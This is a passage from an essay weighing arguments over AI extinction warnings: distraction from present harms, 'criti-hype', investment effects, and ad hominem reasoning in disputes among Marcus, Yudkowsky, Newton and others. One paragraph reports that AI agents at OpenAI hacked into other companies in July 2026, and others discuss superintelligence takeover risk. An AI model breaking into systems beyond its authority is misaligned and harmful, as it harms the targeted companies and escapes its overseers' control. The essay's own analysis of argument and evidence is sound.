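Marcus could reasonably answer that his 3% is a rough guess and that many catastrophes would go far beyond his threshold. A 10% chance of a war that killed half of humanity would mean 400 million expected deaths. But then the priorities depend on numbers that nobody knows well, and he can't settle them just by saying that catastrophe is more likely.

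A better argument for his position is that many precautions against catastrophe also make extinction less likely. Vermeer recommends having fewer nuclear weapons, watching more closely for new diseases and investing in AI safety research, all of which would be worth doing even if extinction were impossible.

The two priorities lead to different answers on whether to stop or slow the development of more powerful AI. Vermeer opposes shutting it down, arguing that people greatly value AI's benefits and should not give them up to avoid a highly uncertain catastrophe. The Observatory considers it irresponsible to wait and see. Vermeer's argument is stronger against a permanent ban than against a pause, since a pause would only delay most of the benefits, though people would also die because cures for diseases came later.

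The case for putting catastrophe first also depends on how much time is left. In July 2025 Brookings argued that more urgent harms should come before existential risk, partly because AI agents were not close to doing AI research "even at the level of a normal human technician". Fourteen months later, AI was visibly speeding up that research. Governments that put off dealing with superintelligence because they think it is far away need to keep checking that estimate.

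## Do extinction warnings distract from present harms or enrich AI companies?

A warning can do harm even if it is true, and Gary Marcus thinks warnings about AI have done harm. Critics who agree with him often combine three complaints: that the warnings draw attention away from harm AI is already doing, that they bring money to the companies being criticized, and that the safety research funded by the warnings' supporters hasn't solved the problem. Marcus made the complaints about money and research in September 2026. The complaint about attention is older, and researchers have tested it more directly.

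### Do warnings distract people?

In 2023 the journal Nature published an editorial against talk of an AI "doomsday". *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) summarizes its argument that such talk encourages countries to race each other and lets a small group of technology executives dominate the debate, while the risks AI poses now get less attention.

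Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested whether extinction warnings distract individual readers. The two political scientists ran three online experiments in 2024 with 10,800 people, 1,500 of them British and the rest American. One group read five headlines, with their opening lines, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Other groups read about immediate harms or about AI's benefits, and a control group read nothing. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times to keep the writing consistent across groups.

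Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely each outcome was within ten years, and how much it would matter. The extinction headlines made people think AI was more capable of causing a catastrophe. The table shows how the same headlines affected people's views of immediate harms, such as bias, misinformation and job losses.

| Rating of immediate harms | February 2024 | May 2024 | June 2024 |
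|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability of causing them (1 to 5) | +0.18 | – | +0.12 |
| Likelihood within ten years (1 to 10) | – | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact if they happen (1 to 10) | – | −0.42 | +0.11 |

If the headlines had distracted people, these numbers should be negative, but only one is. Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses in advance. Testing that many at the usual 5% level can be expected to produce three or four false positives by chance alone, so they adjusted their results to allow for this. After the adjustment, the drop of 0.42 narrowly missed statistical significance, and it did not appear again in the larger June experiment. That experiment included only Americans, though, so British readers may respond differently.

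Participants read five headlines in a few minutes, while newspaper readers have had years of coverage. Participants also rate how bad each harm is, which brings the harm back to mind. Someone distracted by extinction stories might never think about biased hiring software until a researcher asked, and then say it worried her a great deal. The LessWrong post *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* therefore goes too far when it cites the experiments to show that the distraction claim "simply is not true". Hoes said more cautiously in a University of Zurich statement that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present ones.

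The experiments also measured attitudes, not budgets or laws. Legislatures have limited time for debate, so one issue may crowd out another there more easily than in a person's mind. Swoboda and colleagues looked at what politicians had done and found little sign of distraction. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed several bills on deepfakes and other current problems but vetoed one aimed at catastrophic risks from the largest models. President Biden's executive order on AI dealt with bias, fraud and lost jobs. Swoboda's co-author Uuk works for the Future of Life Institute, which organized the 2023 pause letter, but anyone can check which bills Newsom signed. A bigger problem is that these examples end in 2024 and can't show whether lawmakers would have done more about present harms if nobody had mentioned extinction.

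Other writers think politicians and regulators are easier to distract than the public. Kayser-Bril (2026), in *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, compares AI companies with the cigarette makers who met in 1953 and agreed to call for more research. He argues that AI companies now fend off regulation by flooding the debate with possible future risks. Robbins (2026), in *The AI Apocalypse is Extremely Boring Now*, reports that a group of British peers, MPs and the Bishop of Hereford warned the prime minister that AI could kill everyone within a decade and asked him to ban superintelligence. Yet AI had not featured when pollsters asked Britons to name, unprompted, the country's biggest issues.

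Robbins shows that some politicians have different priorities from their voters, but not that the letter displaced other issues. To show that, somebody would have to compare regulators' budgets, research grants or parliamentary time before and after extinction became a popular subject, and allow for everything else that changed. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, a September 2026 review, treats the effect on funding and regulators' attention as an open question. So there is decent evidence that a brief warning does not make people care less about present harms, but very little evidence on whether warnings have that effect on governments.

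### Criti-hype

Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026) quotes Lee Vinsel, a Virginia Tech professor who coined the word "criti-hype" for criticism that "both feeds and feeds on hype". Critics do this when they accept a seller's boast about what a product can do and then complain about the consequences.

*To Be, Or Not To Be?* (2024) gives a good example from emotion recognition, software that supposedly reads people's feelings from their faces. Senator Jeff Merkley worried that governments could use it to pick out dissidents in a crowd with great accuracy. But if the software doesn't work, a senator's fear that it works too well is excellent advertising for the companies selling it. A law against using it on protesters would also leave job applicants unprotected, and they may lose work if it misreads their faces.

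Jacobin applies the idea to extinction. If a technology is powerful enough to kill everybody, it must also be worth a large share of society's money. Serazio's *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch* (2026) makes the same point about office software, since an AI that could end civilization can surely answer email. Neither accuses the people giving the warnings of lying. Serazio thinks a warning can be both alarmist and advertising, whether or not the speaker intends it, and Jacobin accepts that Coxon and Hubinger are sincere.

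Calling a warning criti-hype assumes that the product can't do what the seller says. If Merkley's software had read minds, he would have been right to worry. AI companies' models have proved theorems and broken into hardened networks, so some of the companies' boasts are true, but others are still predictions about superintelligence. People therefore have to work out what AI can do, or will soon be able to do, before they can tell whether an extinction warning is criti-hype.

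### Do warnings bring in money?

In his September post, Marcus wrote that every time risk proponents "scream that AI is going to kill us all", venture capitalists invest billions more. The timing of AI investment loosely fits his claim. Serazio notes that investors have put hundreds of billions of dollars into AI since the pause letter of March 2023. Funding for generative AI (systems that produce content such as text and images) grew almost eightfold between 2022 and 2023, to $25.2 billion.

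Swoboda and colleagues, who cite that figure, found no evidence that warnings caused the growth. They think ChatGPT, released at the end of 2022, is a simpler explanation. It impressed investors and frightened researchers at the same time, so the growth and the warnings could both have resulted from its release.

To separate the two causes, a researcher would need a warning that came without any news about AI's abilities. Hubinger's post of September 2026 comes close. If shares of listed AI companies rose relative to other technology shares in the hours after the post, that would support Marcus. A researcher could also show investors two versions of the same pitch, only one of which mentioned extinction, and ask how much they would invest.

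The nearest thing to direct evidence is a set of interviews in Axios' *AI doomerism isn't on investors' list of worries* (2026). Some investors liked the attention that the warnings brought Anthropic before its share sale. One view was that a big enough threat makes spending on AI a necessity rather than a luxury. But the investor Paul Kedrosky said investors were "all over the map", and that some feared doom talk would lead the White House to take a stake in Anthropic. Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, disagrees with Marcus about the overall effect. He thinks such talk scares investors off, according to AI CERTs' *Doom Narratives Threaten AI Investment Momentum*.

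Anthropic's finances also give investors good reasons to buy its shares, even if they have never heard of extinction risk from AI. Its revenue is growing fast. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports, from the document the company filed before selling shares, that its operations brought in $3.9 billion more cash than they used in the first half of 2026.

*Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the filing warns of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". But Mowshowitz found that the filing mentions existential risk only briefly and plays the danger down, because Anthropic wanted to look as much like a normal company as possible. If extinction warnings were a sales pitch, it would be strange to tone them down in a document written for investors. This is only weak evidence, however, because companies list risks in such filings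 partly to protect themselves from lawsuits.

Marcus's case is stronger for the industry's early years, when AGI was an eccentric interest and one enthusiast could make a difference. In February 2023 Sam Altman tweeted that Eliezer Yudkowsky had "done more to accelerate AGI than anyone else". In the same tweet, reproduced in the newsletter Smoking Robot (2023), Altman credited Yudkowsky with helping DeepMind get funded and playing a critical part in the decision to start OpenAI. *How Peter Thiel’s Relationship With Eliezer Yudkowsky Launched the AI Revolution* (Hagey, 2025) also describes how Yudkowsky helped connect DeepMind with Thiel, a billionaire investor. According to Jacobin, OpenAI was founded to compete with DeepMind partly out of fear of a dangerous AI.

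Altman may have been needling a critic. Yudkowsky also began as an enthusiast, so not all of his influence came from his warnings. But Yudkowsky persuaded some rich and ambitious people that superintelligence was possible and would matter more than anything else, and some of them decided to build it. Marcus has reasonable evidence that early warnings helped start these companies, but much less for his claim that each new warning brings in billions more.

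### Has the safety research failed?

Marcus also says that people who warn about AI risk have sponsored safety work, but that none of it has produced "a demonstrated, implemented solution to the core problem". He is right if the core problem is aligning a superintelligence, and Hubinger's admission that Anthropic has no plan for doing so confirms this.

But an unsolved problem is not a reason to worry less. People who warn of extinction are warning partly about the lack of a reliable way to align a superintelligence, and their case would be much weaker if years of research had produced one. Marcus agreed in 2025 that nobody knows how to solve alignment.

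Marcus's standard is also very hard to meet, because nobody can demonstrate that a method aligns a superintelligence before one exists. For now, even excellent research could show only that the method works on weaker systems. And the money is small for the industry. Marcus thinks risk proponents have received perhaps a billion dollars or more, while Anthropic alone has raised $141 billion. He may be right that they spent it badly, but to show that, he would need to look at what the research achieved on weaker systems and what else the money could have bought.

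### "Why are you working on this at all?"

Marcus put this question in June 2023 to people who believed in existential risk and were building AI anyway, calling it "a pretty fair question to ask" in an interview published in the Taipei Times. Some people ask it to suggest that the builders don't believe what they say. Marcus no longer thinks so. In 2026 he wrote that there was good reason to think at least some companies do believe it, and he found it terrifying that they had talked themselves into continuing.

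Their usual justification, according to Jacobin, is that if conscientious people don't build the technology, less scrupulous people will. Whether that makes sense depends on how joining affects the race. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a careless company would build a superintelligence with a 10% chance of catastrophe, and a careful one with a 6% chance. If the careful company enters and has an even chance of finishing first, the overall risk falls to 8%. But if competition makes both companies hurry, adding three percentage points to each figure, the overall risk is 11%. That is higher than the original 10%, so the careful company should have stayed out.

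Anthropic shows signs of such hurry. According to Mowshowitz, the company says in its filing that it plans to have AI improve AI and will lose to its rivals if it doesn't manage this. Anthropic will not slow down on its own. Current Affairs' *If You Think Your Product Could Wipe Out Humanity, It Shouldn’t Exist* turns Marcus's question into a demand. But if one company quit, its rivals would stay in the race, so the demand makes more sense as a call for a law that binds them all. Neither the question nor the companies' answer shows how dangerous a superintelligence would be.

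### Bad effects and true warnings

Suppose an engineer correctly warns that the dam above a town has a one-in-ten chance of bursting this winter. House prices collapse, a speculator buys half the valley cheaply, and two people die in a car crash as they leave. The dam is still just as likely to burst. Now suppose that she misread her instruments and the dam is sound. The alarmed town inspects everything it owns and finds a bridge that is about to fall, so her mistake saves lives, even though she was wrong about the dam.

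The effects of a warning therefore don't show whether it is true, but they matter a great deal in deciding whether and how to give it. The engineer might tell the emergency services before she tells the newspapers, or publish an evacuation plan along with the warning. People who warn about extinction from AI face similar choices. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that messages about extinction have not mobilized the public for long, and that people become more concerned about AI when they hear about its effects on jobs, relationships and mental health.

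Warning about a risk can increase it. If talk of extinction speeds up the race to superintelligence, and superintelligence is deadly, the people giving the warnings have made everyone less safe. This is the most damaging version of Marcus's complaint, and Yudkowsky ought to take it seriously given his own views. But it depends on superintelligence being deadly, so Marcus can't also use it as a reason to think the danger is small.

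Marcus could make the better argument that people should demand stronger evidence before giving a warning that does harm. Suppose evacuating the town costs $2 million and would prevent $100 million of damage if the dam burst. The engineer should speak up if she thinks the chance of a burst is above 2%. If her warning would also cause a panic costing $3 million, she should wait until she thinks the chance is above 5%.

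The same calculation can favor warning about extinction, because the possible loss is so large. *Big bang, low bar*, a reply to the Nature editorial, defends the principle that the worse a disaster would be, the more improbable it must be before people can safely ignore it. But this principle supports a warning only if the warning does some good. If the warning mainly attracts money to the companies building the technology, a larger possible disaster makes the warning worse. People who warn of extinction therefore need some evidence that their warnings help, as well as evidence that the danger is real.

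How much evidence an extinction warning needs also depends on its content. "This could kill everyone, and governments should investigate" needs less support than "we will probably all be dead by 2030". Reassurance also affects what people do. When Marcus tells readers that they needn't worry about extinction by 2030, some will stop pressing for precautions, which could do great harm if he is wrong.

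## When is it a mistake to judge a claim by who makes it?

A warning's effects don't show whether it is true, and the character of the person giving it usually doesn't either. Yet people on every side of the argument over AI and extinction spend a lot of time discussing one another. Gary Marcus's critics mention that he sells books about the AI industry's faults, and Anthropic's critics mention that it sells shares. Philosophers call this an ad hominem argument (Latin for "to the person"), because it attacks a claim using facts about the person who makes it.

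### Kinds of personal attack

The crudest form of this mistake is personal abuse. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fallacies* gives the example of someone who rejects Thompson's proposal for some wetlands because Thompson was arrested last year for hunting without a license. She may still have a very good plan, even though she broke the law.

A subtler mistake is to dismiss a claim because the person making it stands to benefit. If factory owners publish studies showing that their pollution is within legal limits, people may reject the studies as self-serving. The studies could still be sound, and measuring the pollution would test them.

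Other attacks accuse people of not acting in line with what they say. Walton (2010), in *Formalization of the ad hominem argumentation scheme*, discusses a parent who tells her child not to smoke, and the child replies that the parent smokes herself. If she has shown the child evidence of what smoking does to the lungs, her own habit doesn't weaken that evidence. Walton calls the child's argument "circumstantial", but the encyclopedia uses that word for the argument from self-interest, so it is clearer to avoid the term.

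Sometimes the alleged inconsistency isn't real. In another of Walton's examples, a critic accuses a hunter of barbarity for killing animals for fun, and the hunter asks why the critic eats meat. The logician Augustus De Morgan answered in 1847 that the comparison would hold only if the critic had become a butcher for amusement. Similarly, someone who warns about superintelligence and then asks a chatbot to check her spelling is not a hypocrite, because she never claimed that using a chatbot this way was dangerous.

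Guilt by association means condemning people for what their associates do. Walton finds it in a public letter by an American celebrity chef, who supported the U.S. Humane Society's campaign to boycott Canadian snow crab, arguing that most of the people who club seals also catch crabs. The boycott would also have hurt crab fishermen who had never clubbed a seal.

The genetic fallacy is broader than a personal attack, because the source of the claim need not be a person. *Genetic Fallacy* (2018), a chapter in a handbook of bad arguments, defines it as arguing for a conclusion based solely on where a claim came from. A chemist's idea might come from a dream and still pass every laboratory test.

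All five turn up in arguments about AI, and anyone can use them against either side. The examples below are invented, though people make milder versions of most of them.

| Kind | Against people who warn of extinction | Against Marcus |
|---|---|---|
| Abuse | Yudkowsky writes Harry Potter fan fiction, so a superintelligence would be harmless | Marcus is always picking fights, so large language models must be reliable |
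| Self-interest | Anthropic is selling shares, so the danger is made up | He sells books attacking the industry, so the industry is fine |
| Inconsistency | They keep building AI, so it can't be dangerous | He signed the pause letter he now criticizes, so the letter did no harm |
| Association | The Unabomber feared technology too, so the fear is deranged | People who think AI is useless like to quote him, so AI can't be overrated |
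| Origin | Machine takeovers come from science fiction, so there will never be one | His doubts began with research on children's verbs, so they don't apply to AI |

These arguments are obviously bad when written out in full. They work because people usually state only the first half and let the audience fill in the rest.

Walton does not think that every personal attack is a mistake. He suggests asking whether there is good evidence for the accusation, whether character matters in this discussion, and how strong the conclusion is. The last question is often the most useful. A child who says "you smoke, so smoking must be safe" is reasoning badly, but could reasonably say "you smoke, so I wonder whether you believe what you're telling me." Every conclusion in the table is too strong in the same way as "smoking must be safe." "Anthropic is selling shares, so I'd like an outsider to check its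 estimate" is a much weaker conclusion, and a reasonable one.

### Ezekiel Bulver

In 1941 the writer C. S. Lewis named a particularly tempting version of the mistake "Bulverism", after an invented boy called Ezekiel Bulver. At the age of five, Bulver hears his father argue that two sides of a triangle are together longer than the third. His mother replies, "Oh you say that because you are a man." Bulver concludes that he never needs to refute anybody again, because he can assume that his opponent is wrong and explain how he came to be so silly.

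Lewis gives the example of a man who believes he has a lot of money in the bank. To find out whether this is wishful thinking, somebody has to go through the man's accounts, because studying his psychology can't settle it. If the sums are right, his wishes don't matter. If the sums turn out to be wrong, it is then legitimate to consider his wishes, which may help to explain the error.

Bulverism is common in arguments about AI because each side has a plausible story about the other's motives. Some say that people who predict doom have lost their religion and want a new apocalypse, or enjoy thinking that their work will decide the fate of the world. Others say that people who dismiss the danger can't bear to think about it, or don't want to admit that a machine might be cleverer than they are. Each story probably fits somebody, but neither is evidence of how hard it is to align a superintelligence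 or whether there is any danger.

When Marcus criticized Yann LeCun's reassurance about AI in 2023, he was right to start with the argument, which he called circular, rather than with LeCun's job at Meta. The argument would have been just as circular if anyone else had made it.

### When the speaker stops mattering

Suppose a friend looks at an outdoor thermometer and tells you it is freezing. How much you believe her depends on her honesty and eyesight. If you then look for yourself and the thermometer reads four degrees below zero, her honesty and eyesight no longer matter, because everything she knew about the temperature came from that thermometer.

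In probability theory, the thermometer is said to "screen off" your friend's report. Eliezer Yudkowsky has applied this idea to arguments and authority. An expert's opinion is evidence because experts tend to have good reasons for what they believe. Once a reader has those reasons and has checked them, the expert's standing has nothing left to add. In symbols:

P(claim | argument, speaker) = P(claim | argument)

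P stands for probability, and the vertical bar means "given". "Claim" is the statement being judged, such as "this bridge will hold a ten-ton truck". "Argument" means the reader has the whole argument and has checked every step. "Speaker" means the reader also knows who made it. The left side is the probability that the bridge will hold, given the checked argument and the engineer's name, and the right side leaves out the name. The two are equal, so learning the name should not change the reader's mind.

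A reader who has fully checked one of Yudkowsky's arguments has no reason to trust it less because he wrote fan fiction, or more because of his early influence on the AI industry.

The computer-checked proof of the Riemann hypothesis is the closest thing to a perfect example of a claim that can be judged apart from who makes it. Claude produced the proof, but mathematicians don't have to trust Claude, because the proof checker Lean accepted every line. The proof would be just as good whoever had submitted it. People still have to make sure that the statement Lean checked is the one they wanted to prove.

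Few arguments are like that, and the equation holds only if the reader can check the premises. The speaker's reputation matters only for the steps the reader has to take on trust. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an argument has ten steps, all of which must be right, and that an expert gets each step right 95% of the time and an amateur 80%. A reader who can't check any of the steps should give the expert's argument about a 60% chance of being sound and the amateur's about 11%. If she checks eight steps and finds them correct, the chances rise to about 90% and 64%. If she checks all ten and finds them correct, both arguments are sound.

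One of those steps, which is easy to overlook, is the assumption that the speaker has left nothing out. Aikin (2025), in *Three Puzzles with Ad Hominem Arguments*, gives the example of young adults carrying book bags on a college campus. They are probably students, unless they are also wearing visitor badges. A speaker could describe the bags accurately and never mention the badges. New facts can undo most arguments about AI in the same way, though they can't undo a valid proof. A reader who checks every sentence in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* is still trusting Yudkowsky and Nate Soares not to have left out evidence against their view. This is one reason why facts about a speaker are sometimes relevant to judging a claim.

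Aikin also separates arguments from testimony, which is a statement people are asked to believe because of who makes it. When Evan Hubinger of Anthropic put the chance of extinction within a decade at over 10%, readers could not check the number by itself, so they had to judge it mostly by what they knew about him. Yudkowsky and Soares, however, gave their reasons in a book. Some of their premises are hard for an outsider to test, but others can be tested just by reading carefully. Remarks about the speaker are therefore much more out of place in a review of their book than in a response to Hubinger's number.

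### How much names sway people

Experiments suggest that people pay attention to who supports a proposal even when they can read the proposal itself. In *Party Over Policy* (2003), the psychologist Geoffrey Cohen reported four studies of attitudes to welfare policy, each with 28 to 79 students. The students read about either a generous welfare plan or a harsh one. When nobody told them which party supported the plan, liberals preferred the generous one and conservatives the harsh one. When the article named a party, students followed their own side almost regardless of what was in the plan, so that liberals supported harsh welfare cuts if they thought Democrats did.

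Besides making students more loyal, the party labels changed their understanding of the facts about the policy and how moral it seemed to them. The students denied that their party had influenced them but thought that parties influenced other people, especially their opponents.

Cohen's samples were small, and party loyalty is an unusually strong influence. In a later experiment with 4,019 American adults, the political scientist Adam Berinsky varied both the parties' positions on a military intervention in South Korea and the facts about it. Switching both parties from opposition to support raised people's support by 12% to 22%. Changing the reasons for the intervention and the likely casualties changed support by 5% to 12%. So people responded to the content, though less than to the parties' positions.

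Scientists do something similar when they review each other's work. Tomkins, Zhang and Heavlin (2017), in *Single versus Double Blind Reviewing at WSDM 2017*, ran an experiment at a computer science conference. Four committee members reviewed each paper, but only two of them could see the authors' names and employers. Both pairs read the same papers, so the quality of the work can't explain a consistent difference between their reviews.

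For the reviewers who saw the names, the odds of recommending a paper were about 1.6 times as high if it had a famous author or came from a top university, and about 2.1 times as high if it came from a top company. If a paper had an even chance with a reviewer who couldn't see the names, a famous author or top university would raise that chance to about 62%, and a top company would raise it to about 68%.

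The reviewers may still have been right to consider names, because they couldn't repeat the experiments and an author's record may be a fair guide to the parts of a paper that nobody can check. But an unknown researcher with an equally good paper was at a disadvantage. Hiding names doesn't completely solve this problem. UKSG's *Blinded versus unblinded review* (2025) describes a newer field study, led by Tim Pleskac of Indiana University, which found that hiding names affects fairness in more complicated ways than many people expect.

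Large language models can show the same bias. In 2025 Federico Germani and Giovanni Spitale of the University of Zurich had four models rate their agreement with 4,800 short texts on social, political and health topics. When no author was given, the models' ratings were very similar. When the researchers said the author was Chinese, all four models, including one made by the Chinese company DeepSeek, tended to agree less with the same texts. People who ask a chatbot to assess an argument about AI risk would do well not to mention who wrote it.

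### Reviewing the authors instead of the book

Some reviews of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* said a lot about its authors and their circle. In *The end is nigh*, a review in the Spectator, Ball (2025) starts with Yudkowsky's early influence on DeepMind and OpenAI. Ball then says that Yudkowsky's Harry Potter fan fiction inspired Caroline Ellison, who ran a trading firm at the center of Sam Bankman-Fried's cryptocurrency collapse, and an activist known as Ziz, whose group faces accusations over a string of murders and suicides. Ball uses the word "cult" for Ziz's group, not for Yudkowsky and Soares, but a hurried reader could easily miss the difference.

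None of these sentences is about whether a superintelligence would kill people. The flattering ones are no more relevant than the others, since a man can help found an industry and still be wrong about where it is going. Ellison and Ziz are not relevant either, because any writer with enough readers will have some who are terrible people.

Ball does address the book's argument. He thinks the book explains current AI models well but never shows how anyone would get from them to a superintelligence, why every safeguard would fail, or why people would necessarily die. He also argues that threatening military strikes on countries that pursue forbidden AI research could start a nuclear war. The first criticism addresses the book's central claim, while the second addresses its proposed remedy, which could be terrible even if the book is right about the danger. He spends several more paragraphs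 on how dull the parables are, which is a good reason not to buy the book but has no bearing on whether its claim is true.

Ball never says that the book is wrong because of Ziz, so he doesn't quite commit the fallacy. His case against the book would be just as strong without the paragraph about Ellison and Ziz. But the paragraph comes before any of the argument, where it can most influence how people read the rest. Scientific American describes this technique, called "poisoning the well", with the example of reminding people that Tom Cruise is a Scientologist before they see his new film, even though they can't judge his acting by his religion.

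The New York Times also likened Yudkowsky and Soares's book to Scientology. If the comparison is about style, it is a literary judgment. If it suggests that people believe the book because they belong to something like a sect, it doesn't show that the book is wrong, because a sect can be right about a matter of fact. A critic would still need to find the mistake in the argument.

A review in The Argument takes the opposite approach. The reviewer, who has argued with Yudkowsky for years, says there is plenty to say about him as a person, but none of it is worth anyone's time when the question is whether everybody is going to die. The review then lists three premises that the book argues for and two that it only assumes. The assumptions are that nobody will soon be able to build a superintelligence that answers questions honestly but has no long-term goals of its own, and that waiting for more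 warning signs makes no sense.

The reviewer, like Ball, finds that the book proves less than it sets out to, but the second review is more useful to a reader. Someone who wants to know whether Yudkowsky and Soares are right could investigate whether companies can make AI smarter without giving it lasting goals. Learning that Caroline Ellison liked a story about Harry Potter gives the reader nothing comparable to investigate.

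### Casey Newton and Gary Marcus

Marcus has both made this kind of argument and been the target of it. In December 2024, the journalist Casey Newton published *The phony comforts of AI skepticism* in Platformer. It divides critics of AI into those who think AI is "real and dangerous", including Newton, and those who think it is "fake and sucks". Newton concedes that Marcus doesn't exactly say AI is fake, but still makes him that camp's main representative. Marcus responded within a day with *Hard-forked! Casey Newton's distorted portrait of Gary Marcus and AI skepticism*, and when Newton defended himself, Marcus followed it with *Casey (Newton) Strikes Out*.

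All three pieces mix remarks about AI with remarks about people. The table shows some of each.

| Piece | About the claim | About the person |
|---|---|---|
| Platformer | GPT-4 correctly answered the prompts that Marcus had used to show up GPT-2 and GPT-3 | Marcus emails journalists who write about the limits of scaling without citing him |
| Marcus, first reply | Getting published examples right does not mean that a model can handle that kind of problem | Newton left out Marcus's six books and his Senate testimony |
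| Marcus, second reply | Google's Gemini 2 scored 35.1 on a test where Gemini 1.5 had scored 34.3 | Newton is one of the industry's "fan boys" |

A reader can check the entries in the middle column. Newton's point about GPT-4 is good evidence that the models were improving. Marcus replied that the models had probably learned the published examples during training and would still fail on slight variations. Anybody could have tested this by writing new problems of the same kind and giving them to both models, and Marcus's emails and six books would not have affected the result.

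Newton's title is close to Bulverism, because it explains why people are skeptical (they find it comforting) before he has shown that they are mistaken. Unlike a Bulverist, he does then argue that they are mistaken. But the explanation doesn't fit Marcus, whose view was not very comforting. He wrote in his reply that large language models were already dangerous, and that a stupid AI can do harm by spreading propaganda or picking targets for weapons.

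Newton also used guilt by association. He wrote that Marcus's arguments lend "a sheen of empirical rigor" to the view that AI is fake, which makes them useful to people who hold it. Marcus gave a good answer, comparing this to admitting that Taylor Swift doesn't endorse murder but adding that some murderers probably enjoy her music.

Marcus's most serious complaint was that Newton got his position wrong. Newton associated him with the view that superintelligence might never arrive and that large language models would soon collapse, as the market for the digital collectibles called NFTs did. Marcus has always said that AGI will come eventually, and he had told Newton so by email the day before. The view Newton described is a straw man, a distorted version of Marcus's position that is easier to attack. Newton partly corrected this later in the essay, where he reported that Marcus expects powerful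 AI to arrive.

But Marcus then made the opposite mistake by appealing to his own standing. He complained that Newton had not mentioned that Forbes called one of his books a must-read or that the New Yorker put another on its list of the best books of 2024. Neither magazine had tested whether large language models were reaching their limits. He also described the ridicule he has put up with, which shows that he is sincere but not that he is correct.

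Marcus admitted that he might be biased and told readers not to take his word for it. He then quoted people who hated Newton's essay, including the writer Ed Zitron, who called its rhetoric "disgraceful". But Zitron was on Marcus's list of fellow skeptics, so he was one of the people Newton was criticizing. The political scientist David Karpf, whom Marcus quoted in his second reply, is a more credible critic because he generally admires Newton's work and still thought Newton had missed the point. Even so, counting who liked or disliked an essay is a poor way to find out what AI can do.

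The personal remarks also hid how much the two men agreed on. Both wanted a dedicated AI regulator, and both thought society should start preparing for AI to become much more dangerous. Marcus, whom Newton had chosen to represent complacency, was also asking for a global treaty. He wrote that he would bet a lot on the progress of large language models slowing down but "wouldn't bet the entire species on it". He said even a 5% chance that he was wrong was reason enough to act immediately.

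Marcus ended his second reply by longing for "the days of academic fair play", not long after calling Newton a fan boy and questioning his manhood. He may not have noticed the contradiction. Aikin argues that people easily spot unfair personal attacks by their opponents, but see their own as legitimate questions about someone's credibility. Cohen's students similarly failed to notice how their parties influenced them.

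Such attacks also affect the audience. In an experiment Aikin describes, people read a balanced article about nanotechnology, and some saw hostile comments underneath. The comments made readers who already had an opinion more extreme in their views, though these readers had learned nothing new about nanotechnology. Someone who followed the quarrel between Newton and Marcus could easily have become surer of their views on large language models too, while remembering mainly the emails and the insults.

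## When do facts about the speaker count as evidence?

Facts about the speaker count as evidence when readers can't fully check an argument themselves. A reader who has checked every step can ignore who made the argument, but almost nobody can check every step of the arguments about AI and extinction. Specialists disagree, for example, about whether training an AI to succeed also gives it lasting goals, and an ordinary reader who wants an answer has to decide which of them to believe.

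### Taking someone's word for it

Some claims about AI rest entirely on the speaker's word. *The problem with P(doom)* (Harford, 2026) reports two from a September 2026 post by Evan Hubinger, who wrote that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans" and put his own estimate at over 10% within a decade. The first claim is about what people at Anthropic think, and Hubinger is in a very good position to know because he works with them. The second is about the future, which he can't observe. A reader could trust him completely about the first and still suspect, as Harford does, that people make up a p(doom) number when a question is too tangled to think through.

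Companies also know things about their own models that outsiders can't check. In July 2026, AI agents at OpenAI hacked into other companies, and OpenAI gave its account at the end of the month. Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien (2026), in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer*, write that the public learned only in August that the incident was much worse than the first announcements had implied. They want AI development to stop, so they have a reason to stress the worst of the story. But they link to an outside investigation by METR, which other people can read. Until METR published it, the public mostly had to rely on OpenAI.

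### Five kinds of evidence

The philosopher Alvin Goldman (2001) asked in *Experts* how someone with no expertise can reasonably choose between two experts who disagree. One of his examples shows why facts about a speaker can matter. Your eyes are closed, and you hear a man describing the make and color of each passing car. You have some reason to believe him until you open your eyes and see that he is wearing a blindfold. The blindfold isn't evidence about the cars, but you should stop relying on his descriptions.

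Goldman lists five things a novice can look at:

1. the arguments the experts give, and their replies to each other
2. whether other experts agree with them
3. how others rate their expertise, including formal credentials
4. their interests and biases
5. their track records

A novice can learn something even from an argument she can't fully assess. If one expert answers every objection and the other keeps leaving objections unanswered, the first probably knows more. Goldman warns against mistaking quickness and fluency for this kind of success, since a well-coached witness can sound better informed than he is. Scott Alexander made a similar concession in his open letter challenging Steven Pinker to a debate about AI, where he agreed that live debates are bad for finding the truth.

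Neither side does very well on this test. RAND had published its study 16 months before Marcus complained, in September 2026, that nobody had properly explained how AI would kill everyone. Collier found that Yudkowsky and Soares had not established the sharp jump in AI's power that their argument depends on. A reader can notice both gaps without knowing how to train a neural network.

### Something to gain

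Goldman cites a 1999 study of published reports on new cancer drugs. It found that 38% of the reports funded by nonprofit organizations reached unfavorable conclusions, compared with only 5% of those funded by drug companies. Some of the difference might be innocent, because a company may prefer to fund studies of its most promising drugs. Still, a patient can learn something useful about a study just from knowing who paid for it.

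Hubinger and Marcus each have a stake in the argument and an audience. May argues in *Why smart people make weak arguments* that intellectuals and artists fear AI will lower their status, and that writers can win attention and influence by telling them what they want to hear. Marcus writes partly for such readers. A safety researcher whose friends all fear superintelligence has a similar incentive to agree with them. Goldman adds that a whole field may exaggerate its findings to attract funding. This is hard for an outsider to detect because the people best able to expose it also benefit from it.

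Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of new evidence, shows how much an interest should matter. The numbers here are invented. A reader thinks there is a 5% chance that some danger is real. Anna gains by giving warnings. She would warn people with probability 0.9 if the danger were real and 0.6 if it were not. After hearing her warning, the reader should put the probability at

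P(real | Anna warns) = (0.05 × 0.9) / (0.05 × 0.9 + 0.95 × 0.6) ≈ 7%

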